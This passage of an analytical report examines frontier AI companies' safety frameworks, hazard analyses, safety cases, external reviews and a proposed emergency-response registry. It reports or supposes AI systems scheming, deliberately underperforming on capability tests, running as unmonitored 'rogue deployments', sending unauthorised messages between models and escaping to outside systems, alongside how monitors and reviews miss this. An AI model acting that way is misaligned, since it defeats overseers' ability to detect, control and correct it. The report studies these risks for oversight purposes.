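The other two patterns make the checks less independent. As agents write more of the company's code, including its tests, their work gradually becomes the standard people use to judge later work. If the agents consistently miss a kind of error, the tests may come to miss it too. Reviewers also read an agent's explanation of a change along with the code, and may confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking whether it should. Giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because the explanation influences even careful readers. A company could try having some reviewers read the code before the explanation.

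The researchers discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They have not shown that the remaining four occur at any company, but safeguards have weakened unnoticed in other industries. Leveson and Thomas discuss the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. The safety system depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty and on airlines training pilots to obey the onboard collision warning if it contradicted the controller. For some time, the control centre had been operating at night with fewer than two controllers on duty. The airline involved had not been giving that training for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking that either condition was met.

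A safeguard can also be missing from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms. The filters had not degraded over time, so FRAM would be the wrong method for finding this gap. Analysts using STECA might have found it by asking who was responsible for confirming that the filters covered every channel, and what feedback that person received.

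### One hazard from cause to loss

The three methods fit together best on hazard H-4, in which the safeguards do not match what the model can do.

Suppose the company has a new model that can work alone for a day, while the old one needed help every hour. The safety officer allows staff to use it before the full audit is finished. Nobody is responsible for updating the monitoring and permissions, so both stay as they were for the old model. The company is now in a hazardous state, although nothing bad has happened and every dashboard looks normal.

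A few weeks later, an agent wrongly concludes that a security check in the company's software is redundant and removes it. The reviewer finds the agent's explanation convincing and approves the change. The monitor flags the session, but the alert arrives after the change is in use. By then, several other agents have built on the altered code, and the engineers can't tell which later changes they can safely undo. This is the loss of control the study examines. If an outsider finds the weakness first, the company may also lose its secrets.

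For H-4, Carlucci and colleagues set three requirements:

- The safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times.
- If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model to work that they can cover.
- If harm results, the company must stop the model, examine everything it did in that period and repair the damage. It must not restart the model until it has confirmed that the safeguards are adequate.

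To meet the second requirement, somebody has to notice the mismatch and have the authority to restrict the model. The STECA analysis could not identify who holds these roles from the public documents. The need for these roles is a better reason to worry about the missing names than the count of 50 gaps.

A company can end up in this state even if it checks a model first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before allowing wider internal use of its agents. Claude Mythos Preview showed its most concerning behaviour only after this review, during monitored internal use. A day was too short to test the model's behaviour on long tasks.

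*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand. These measures would make such a mismatch less likely, but they don't settle who would restrict a model if a mismatch occurred.

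### Combining the findings with outside conditions

Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the company, so rivals, attackers and regulators are outside it. Each hazard is therefore an internal condition, and an analyst can look for the external conditions that would turn it into a failure of the company's safety framework. The following combinations are examples of this, not findings of the study:

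| Internal condition | External condition | How the framework could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the safeguards takes weeks | Rivals release new models faster | The company rushes out upgrades and rarely has safeguards that match its latest model |
| Orders to stop an agent come hours late | The agent can reach another organisation's systems | The harm spreads outside the company before anyone intervenes |
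| Nobody is responsible for reporting incidents | Other companies use similar agents | The regulator hears too late to warn them |
| Reviewers rely on the agents' explanations | Skilled attackers are studying the company's software | An attacker finds a weakness that the reviewers approved |

The second row resembles an incident a month after the study came out, when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test that the company's monitors did not cover.

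Some of these conditions can be simulated. Suppose the company upgrades its model every eight weeks and takes three weeks to adjust the safeguards each time. The safeguards are then out of date 37.5% of the time (3 ÷ 8). If competition pushes the company to upgrade every four weeks, the safeguards are out of date 75% of the time, even though the safety team works as fast as before. An analyst could vary the upgrade interval, the adjustment time and the delay in stopping an agent, and search for combinations in which the framework fails.

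In this example, the company could avoid the mismatch by not using a new model until its safeguards are ready. That would delay each upgrade by three weeks, and the company would be most tempted to skip the wait when its rivals were moving fastest.

### How far to trust the results

The study describes companies as their documents present them, but people often don't work the way the documents prescribe. The researchers accept this and present their findings as a demonstration of the methods, not as claims about any particular company. Another application of STPA to AI, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also uses a hypothetical case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chats.

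Different analysts would probably have found different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for methods that depend on judgement, and say the methods make those judgements visible. Leveson and Thomas are more confident in STPA, which Leveson developed. They report that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, plus many more problems. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two similar methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They checked whether people got consistent results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference. STPA identified more risks than the other two methods, but all three showed only weak to moderate consistency and accuracy.

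STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), which compared four methods, including FRAM. STPA found the largest share of the risks in a benchmark analysis and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst applied each method, so the person using STPA may have been better at finding risks. A company could depend less on one person's judgement by having two teams do the analysis separately and then compare their lists.

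FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately works against the safeguards. That is one of the main dangers safety frameworks are meant to address. A company would need to test that possibility in other ways, such as having outsiders attack its safety case.

The researchers gave no probabilities and did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often anything goes wrong. That was sensible, but without a ranking, a safety team has eight hazards, 35 types of explanation and no indication of where to start. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine and faced the same problem. Hospital staff gave priority to scenarios that resembled recent experiences or seemed to lack good safeguards. According to the paper, the resulting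 priorities are subjective and don't apply to other hospitals. An AI company could accept that limitation, since it needs priorities only for itself.

A company also has records that outsiders lack. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the agents' activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of changes each reviewer handles, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A trend is more useful than a single figure. If reviewers who used to handle 20 changes in an eight-hour day now handle 60, the average time per change has fallen from 24 minutes to 8.

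Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind each safeguard and deciding in advance when to check them. For instance, the designers of the airliner collision-avoidance system assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, so more air traffic would be a reason to re-examine the design. An observable sign that a failure condition is approaching is called a signpost. An AI company could treat every model upgrade as a signpost and require a named person to confirm that the monitoring and permissions still fit the upgraded model.

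Some of these figures would help an attacker if published in full, so the researchers propose that companies publish totals or redacted figures and give an auditor the complete data in confidence. But the totals can hide the cases that matter most. A company might truthfully report a typical time of 20 minutes from alert to intervention, and only the auditor would know that one alert in twenty takes more than three hours.

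## Outside review and red-teaming of safety arguments

Carlucci and colleagues took companies' documents at face value, whereas red teams and outside reviewers start from distrust and try to prove a company wrong about its own safety.

A company might rely on a filter and account reviews to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. Testers can attack the model by switching off the filter and looking for requests that draw out dangerous help. They can attack a safeguard by leaving the filter on and trying to get past it. METR did something similar when it red-teamed the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Reviewers can attack the argument by asking why the company believes that the filter and account reviews are enough. They might notice that staff look at one account at a time, so an attacker could split the work among ten accounts without any of them looking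 suspicious.

A company's safety argument can be wrong even if the model and its safeguards pass every test, because the company may have tested the wrong things. Reviewers can look for flaws in the argument without access to the model, but only if the company has written down its reasoning.

### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a way of writing that reasoning down. Engineers in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage anyone to ask whether the whole system was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative that emerged, in which the developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence and specifies the conditions under which the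 argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

One illustrative objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. No company could demonstrate this from a clean record, because by the 3/*N* rule for tests without failures, it would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. It has to support the claim another way, such as by showing that the model lacks an ability that any such disaster would require.

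Buhl and colleagues say that a company making a safety case must show that it followed its safety framework and also explain why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument may not hold. Here are some for an invented company that wants to sell a model with ordinary safeguards:

| Step in the argument | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
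| The model scored below the capability threshold | The testers gave it poor tools, or it held back |
| A model below the threshold adds little to anyone's ability to make a weapon | Someone could combine its help with that of another company's model |
| The model's abilities will not change before the next test | Users may build tools that let it do more |
| Customers will use it much as the testers did | A customer may run thousands of copies together |

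Each defeater is a possible failure condition for the framework. The company can answer it with evidence, change the plan so that the defeater no longer matters, or accept the remaining risk and say why. An unanswered defeater means that the company has not yet shown the model to be safe, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

Critics say safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

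### Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two main claims:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances.
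- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the model's aims don't matter, so Google DeepMind could avoid the harder task of proving that those aims are good. The company supported the first claim with published research and an analysis of possible threats, and the second with tests on simulated tasks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped to develop. Reviewers using this method break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then look for reasons to doubt them, called defeaters. They accept the conclusion only when no credible doubt remains that could change it. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Each first read the case alone, so that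 nobody's objections would influence the others. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out how the model could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments against the company's conclusion.

Several problems came from unclear terms in Google DeepMind's claim. It had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search and Android.

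They also asked how long the case would remain valid. Google DeepMind expected it to hold into the near future, but its engineers were working to improve its models' planning, creativity and understanding of other minds because these abilities make models more useful. The same abilities also make models better at deception, which would undermine the case.

### Testing the two claims

Barrett and colleagues argued against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two accidents in which nobody at the company had to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

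These examples have two weaknesses. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and a model that wanted to cause such an accident would have to find a suitable change and get it accepted. But the CrowdStrike accident contradicts Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If one bad change can do that much damage, a saboteur may need only to make the change look like an honest mistake. The reviewers also found that the company had supported this premise with little more than a short comparison to human employees.

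For the claim about Gemini's abilities, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time and a model with it would fail 10% of the time. Seeing the model fail would then raise a reviewer's confidence that the ability is missing from 50% to about 90%. But if a capable model might hold back, and so would fail 80% of the time, the same result would raise that confidence only to 54%.

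Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the tested abilities on the company's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They published no numerical estimates of their own because these would have been too subjective. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming.

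Google DeepMind had set out to show in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. After the review, the evidence supported only the claim that the model had not reliably shown certain abilities on one set of tasks. That is a useful research result, but a manager could not rely on it to justify giving the model access to critical systems.

The counter-cases would apply to other companies too. One is that the comparison between AI systems and employees is flawed, because AI systems work faster, can produce more than people can realistically check, and may all make the same mistake at once. Another is that testing the product is not enough. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices also expect evidence about how an organisation works, such as whether its staff follow sound procedures.

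A Google DeepMind researcher clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. Barrett and colleagues report no reply to their criticisms. The company's best available defence is that it may have meant the case as exploratory research. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and some of the reasons its argument might fail, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

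The reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, noticed many of the problems on first reading, without an elaborate method. The full analysis left out a few of these early doubts, including the point that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July 2026 suggest that this point deserved more attention.

One round of review took about four person-months. Six people working full-time could do that in about three weeks, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be at the Critical level. A review that began at the announcement would have left less than a week to fix any problems, so reviewers would need to start before the company knows whether its model is dangerous.

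Even a good review achieves little if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make poor understanding more likely. They propose that decision-makers write down why they think they understand a case well enough and what they don't understand. An assessor could then test whether they can explain the argument, challenge it, and predict how the system would behave. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

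### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The DeepMind reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents. METR had much more access for its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026 after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could use the companies' most capable internal models and see confidential information, including details of the companies' own use of them.

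METR studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and the companies' monitoring. These are worth studying together because a capable model is less worrying if it isn't inclined to misbehave or if staff would quickly catch it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This does not imply that any agents had done so, or that they could have gone on to cause a catastrophe.

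The finding does not contradict Google DeepMind's safety case, which concerned an older model and a much more serious outcome. But it came only about a year after the safety case, which supports the reviewers' complaint that the company had not said when its case would expire. By May 2026, a company relying on a 2025 argument that its models could not scheme would have had good reason to revisit it.

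METR believes that no earlier independent study of catastrophic risks from AI development was as rigorous. This is METR's own judgment, but few outsiders have had comparable access.

### Grading the frameworks

Because safety frameworks are published, reviewers who work from the text alone can cover many companies with few resources. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises higher marks than phrases such as "may consider".

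| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve | Best mark on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **20%** | **18%** | **54%** |

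The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. Such a company could score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from older industries. Immature science explains little of that gap, because the missing pieces are mostly named roles, audits and the power to challenge decisions.

The individual scores are more useful than the totals for identifying failure conditions. All twelve companies scored 10% or less both on finding kinds of risk that nobody had thought of and on using red-teaming results to update their understanding of how harm could happen. Seven scored zero for internal audit. A red team at a company with scores like these might discover a new kind of attack, and nothing in the framework would require anyone to reconsider the thresholds.

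The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues held a young field to the standards of industries with decades of practice. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20% because it also counted evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The graders disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can check the grading.

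### The case that the frameworks are overconfident

Collman, Rogero and Brewer took a less formal approach in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 critique of five frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, published it, though the three wrote in a personal capacity. None of the five frameworks led to the four estimates they say a framework should produce: the chance that the company fails to anticipate a danger, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards, and the risk left over after all of this.

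One technique outside reviewers have used is to add words that a company left out. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a Critical Capability Level, the reviewers inserted "assessed as" before "reaching". The added words make it clear that the company had no plan for models that had reached the level without anyone noticing.

Some advocates of outside review want companies to publish numerical risk estimates, even if these are guesses, so that others can criticise them. Suppose a company put the chances of missing a danger, failing to detect it and lacking safeguards at 10% each. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 27% (1 − 0.9³), which might surprise a board that had found each figure tolerable. Readers can mistake a published guess for a measurement, but a company could reduce that risk by giving a wide range and its reasons.

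Collman and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic's policy had dropped a commitment to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. The commitment was gone by March 2025, although the promise to pause remained. They called the omission concerning, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise as well. Anyone could have found this warning sign by comparing two public versions of the policy.

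One valid finding does not show that the method is reliable. The critique makes many complaints, and it was written by people who believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, so they were unlikely to find any framework reassuring. But readers can check the deleted sentence without sharing that belief.

Outsiders can read a framework to find undefined terms, unsupported steps, missing roles and promises that have disappeared, but they cannot tell from it whether staff follow it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI, the developer of Grok, released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and tests), despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Conversely, a careful company may write little down. The grading also did not measure quality, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that is far too high to catch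 a dangerous model.

### Access, independence and staff who can speak

Reviewers need a company's cooperation to learn what happens inside it, and relying on that cooperation can compromise them. METR says AI companies have given it tokens and access to their models. Despite this support, METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. The greater danger may be that a company invites a critical reviewer back on narrower terms, or not at all.

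Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company withholding evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Readers would then at least know which steps they were taking on trust.

Reviewers also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, whose staff were examining it from outside.

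OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. OpenAI has not published the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

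The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit outside auditors.

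The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot share, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. Both sides could be partly right if Korbak told METR something useful that OpenAI's rules did not allow him to share. But other employees saw METR's main technical contact lose his job and heard him say that his conversations with METR were the reason. Some will probably be more guarded with the next reviewer, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

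OpenAI continued working with METR, and on 16 November it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

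OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the pilot's rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and discussions with employees. The rules on discussions matter most for staff in Korbak's position. An employee needs to know in advance what they may tell an assessor without asking a manager, and who will decide if the company later objects. The assessor should hear promptly if the company dismisses or reassigns someone who has been helping them, and should be free to say so in public.

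## A proposed registry of planned responses

OpenAI and its outside assessors now have written rules for working together, but AI developers, cloud companies and governments have few such arrangements for an emergency. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what these organisations would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a registry where these organisations would file their response plans in advance.

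### Planning for failed prevention

Mengesha's first premise is that even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably let something through. If a company's safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The second premise is that nobody can deal with the consequences alone. A developer can switch off its own service, but it needs a cloud provider to shut down a stolen copy on rented servers. Mengesha finds that the frameworks have clear triggers for a developer's own decisions but none for dangers that cross the usual categories. One example is a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories. Another is a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the situation is.

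Events since then fit this account. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took five days to say publicly that its models were responsible. In RAND's exercises, officials lost time debating whether they faced a crisis. California requires developers to report serious incidents to the regulator, but these reports don't cover what other organisations are about to do.

The third premise is that incentives tend to lead each company to prepare less than would be best for everyone. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

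### Games with an uncertain danger point

Mengesha supports this argument with results from laboratory games about climate change, published by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in 2014. Players in such games can pay into a common pot to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money would be enough, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

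To see why, suppose ten players can each pay £10 into a pot, and each loses £30 if the pot is too small. If everyone knows the pot needs £100 and the other nine have paid, the tenth player can avoid a £30 loss by paying £10. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from £0 to £200 with equal probability. One player's £10 reduces the chance of disaster by only five percentage points, which is worth £1.50 to that player. All ten payments together reduce it by 50 points, which is worth £15 to each player. Each player therefore does better by keeping the money, even though everyone would be better off if all ten paid.

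Mengesha attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what others will do. Publishing everyone's plans would help when everyone wants to act and is waiting to see whether the others will. Companies that profit from leaving precautions to others would also need a penalty or a reward. In the invented game, for example, a player who knew that the other nine would pay would still gain £8.50 by refusing.

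### How the registry would work

Mengesha calls the proposal a Scenario Response Registry. It has four steps:

1. An independent panel, whose members rotate, writes a library of scenarios and specifies the harm each could cause.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has committed.
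3. A public authority compares the plans, identifies gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The participants rehearse, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The filings would have a standard format and a date, so the authority could compare them and see who had changed a plan. The scenarios could be public, while only the authority and the organisations involved would see the responses. Companies would also explain how they get from a warning to a decision, because a list of triggers does not show how a company will weigh its options.

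Other fields already do parts of this. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to agree on terms during an incident. Mengesha accepts that AI is harder to fit into such a system because its harms cross categories and the industry lacks decades of practice. Even under the health regulations, countries have promised more than they can do.

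A basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and could start in one country. Amodei welcomes steps the White House has taken towards an incident hotline with China. Officials with a hotline would still need to know what the other side planned to do after the call.

### Two plans that wait for each other

Suppose the panel's scenario is that thieves have copied an unreleased model and are running it on rented servers. A developer and a cloud provider file these invented plans:

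| Organisation | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | A cloud provider confirms that our model is on its servers | We send the provider a digital fingerprint for finding every copy |
| **Cloud provider** | The developer's fingerprint matches a program on our servers | We shut down the accounts running it within an hour |

Both plans are sensible. The developer does not want to share the fingerprint freely because thieves who obtained it could disguise their copy, and the provider does not want to cut off a hospital based on a rumour.

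The provider notices suspicious activity and calls the developer. The developer won't send the fingerprint without confirmation, which the provider can't give without the fingerprint. Both companies are following their plans, but the stolen model keeps running.

Someone reading either plan alone would probably approve it. The authority could find the problem by drawing an arrow from each organisation to the one it is waiting for and looking for loops. If filings were standardised, software could also find longer loops, such as one where a developer is waiting for a regulator, the regulator for a cloud provider, and the cloud provider for the developer.

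Either company could break this loop. The developer could send the fingerprint to a named security team on suspicion alone, or the provider could freeze suspicious accounts if it had no answer after two hours. Doing both would also protect against one company failing to respond. A drill might then reveal a practical problem, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at weekends.

### Turning a failure condition into a signpost

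A registry is of little use if nobody notices when a trigger occurs. In assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army, planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail. For each one, they choose a signpost (a warning that the assumption may be failing), an action to help keep the assumption true, and another to prepare for its failure. In adaptive planning, they also decide beforehand which action each warning will trigger and what to do next if that action is not enough.

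Take the company that promises to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. It assumes that it can finish them before a rival releases a similar model. If it expects the rival's release in 20 weeks and its own safeguards in 12, it has a margin of eight weeks. That margin can be the signpost:

| Margin | Action decided in advance |
|---|---|
| Six weeks or more | A named manager updates both estimates every week |
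| Below six weeks | The company moves engineers from products to safeguards |
| Below three weeks | An outside reviewer starts checking the unfinished safeguards |
| Below zero | The company withholds the model for at least eight more weeks, unless the board publicly votes otherwise |

The warning has to come early enough for the action to work. Suppose the engineers need five weeks to make a difference, and the margin shrinks by a week every week because work on the safeguards has stalled. If they move when the margin reaches six weeks, they start to help with one week left, but if they wait until it reaches four, the rival releases its model before they can help.

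In May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw unauthorised messages between models, but the company had no planned response to this warning. A rule requiring the tests to stop until a named person had investigated such messages might have prevented the July break-in.

Mengesha also wants some triggers to come from outside the company and to measure effects on society as well as technical performance. For example, a rise in cyberattacks on hospitals might reveal a danger that a developer's own tests had missed.

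### False alarms and late warnings

An early trigger gives people more time but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a company follows the margin on 100 projects, ten of which are heading for trouble. A late or missed warning costs 20 units and a false alarm costs one. All these figures are invented:

| Trigger | Warnings in time | Late or missed warnings | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
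| Margin below eight weeks | 9 | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Margin below six weeks | 7 | 3 | 9 | 69 |
| Margin below three weeks | 4 | 6 | 2 | 122 |

The earliest trigger looks best if managers act on every alarm, but 30 of its 39 alarms are false, and Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. If false alarms led managers to ignore half of all this trigger's alarms, it would give only 4.5 useful warnings on average. Its total cost would rise to 125 (5.5 × 20 + 15), making it the worst of the three if managers still took the other triggers seriously.

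The company can reduce this problem by holding a one-hour meeting at the first alarm and moving engineers only if the margin shrinks further. It also has to keep the estimates current. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

### Vague plans, empty promises and secrets

Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Precise triggers reduce managers' freedom and weaken a company's position in negotiations with regulators and rivals. Anthropic, for example, can "strongly consider" a pause and then decide against it without breaking a promise. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Those are real incentives, but without drills the authority might reward the best-written plan and relax its supervision of a company that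 can't carry it out.

A company may also file a plan it does not intend to follow. To deter this, Mengesha proposes a bond that the company would lose if it failed to act when its trigger arrived. The bond would have to be large. If a company could save $100 million by ignoring its plan and had a 50% chance of getting caught, a bond of less than $200 million would not deter it. The company might also deny that the trigger had arrived. OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying Astra might be at the Critical level to saying it was. An outsider would therefore need the power to decide when a trigger had arrived.

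Secrecy is a harder problem because the best signposts are often commercially sensitive, like the evidence about research speed that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Mengesha proposes different levels of access, so an authority might see the figures while other participants learned only that a company had crossed a threshold. Rivals would then have to trust the authority. Anyone who stole the filings would also learn how every participant planned to respond to an attack.

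Mengesha lists further dangers, including that companies might influence the panel to leave out awkward scenarios and that participants might mistake a filed plan for adequate preparation. The proposal is tentative and depends on the claim that imperfect coordination now is better than perfect coordination later. That claim is reasonable for emergency contacts and shared procedures, which require few resources, but less convincing for bonds and regulatory rewards, since a badly designed reward could make supervision worse.

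### When a shared plan may be illegal

Companies that file plans to slow down together could be sued. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

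A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did consider the reasons. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

A company that decides alone to pause runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement with a rival. A joint pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors. But Felstead points out that these features also help to prove an illegal agreement. Mengesha's registry could include most of these features.

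The danger became concrete in September 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that coordination could begin without an antitrust exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

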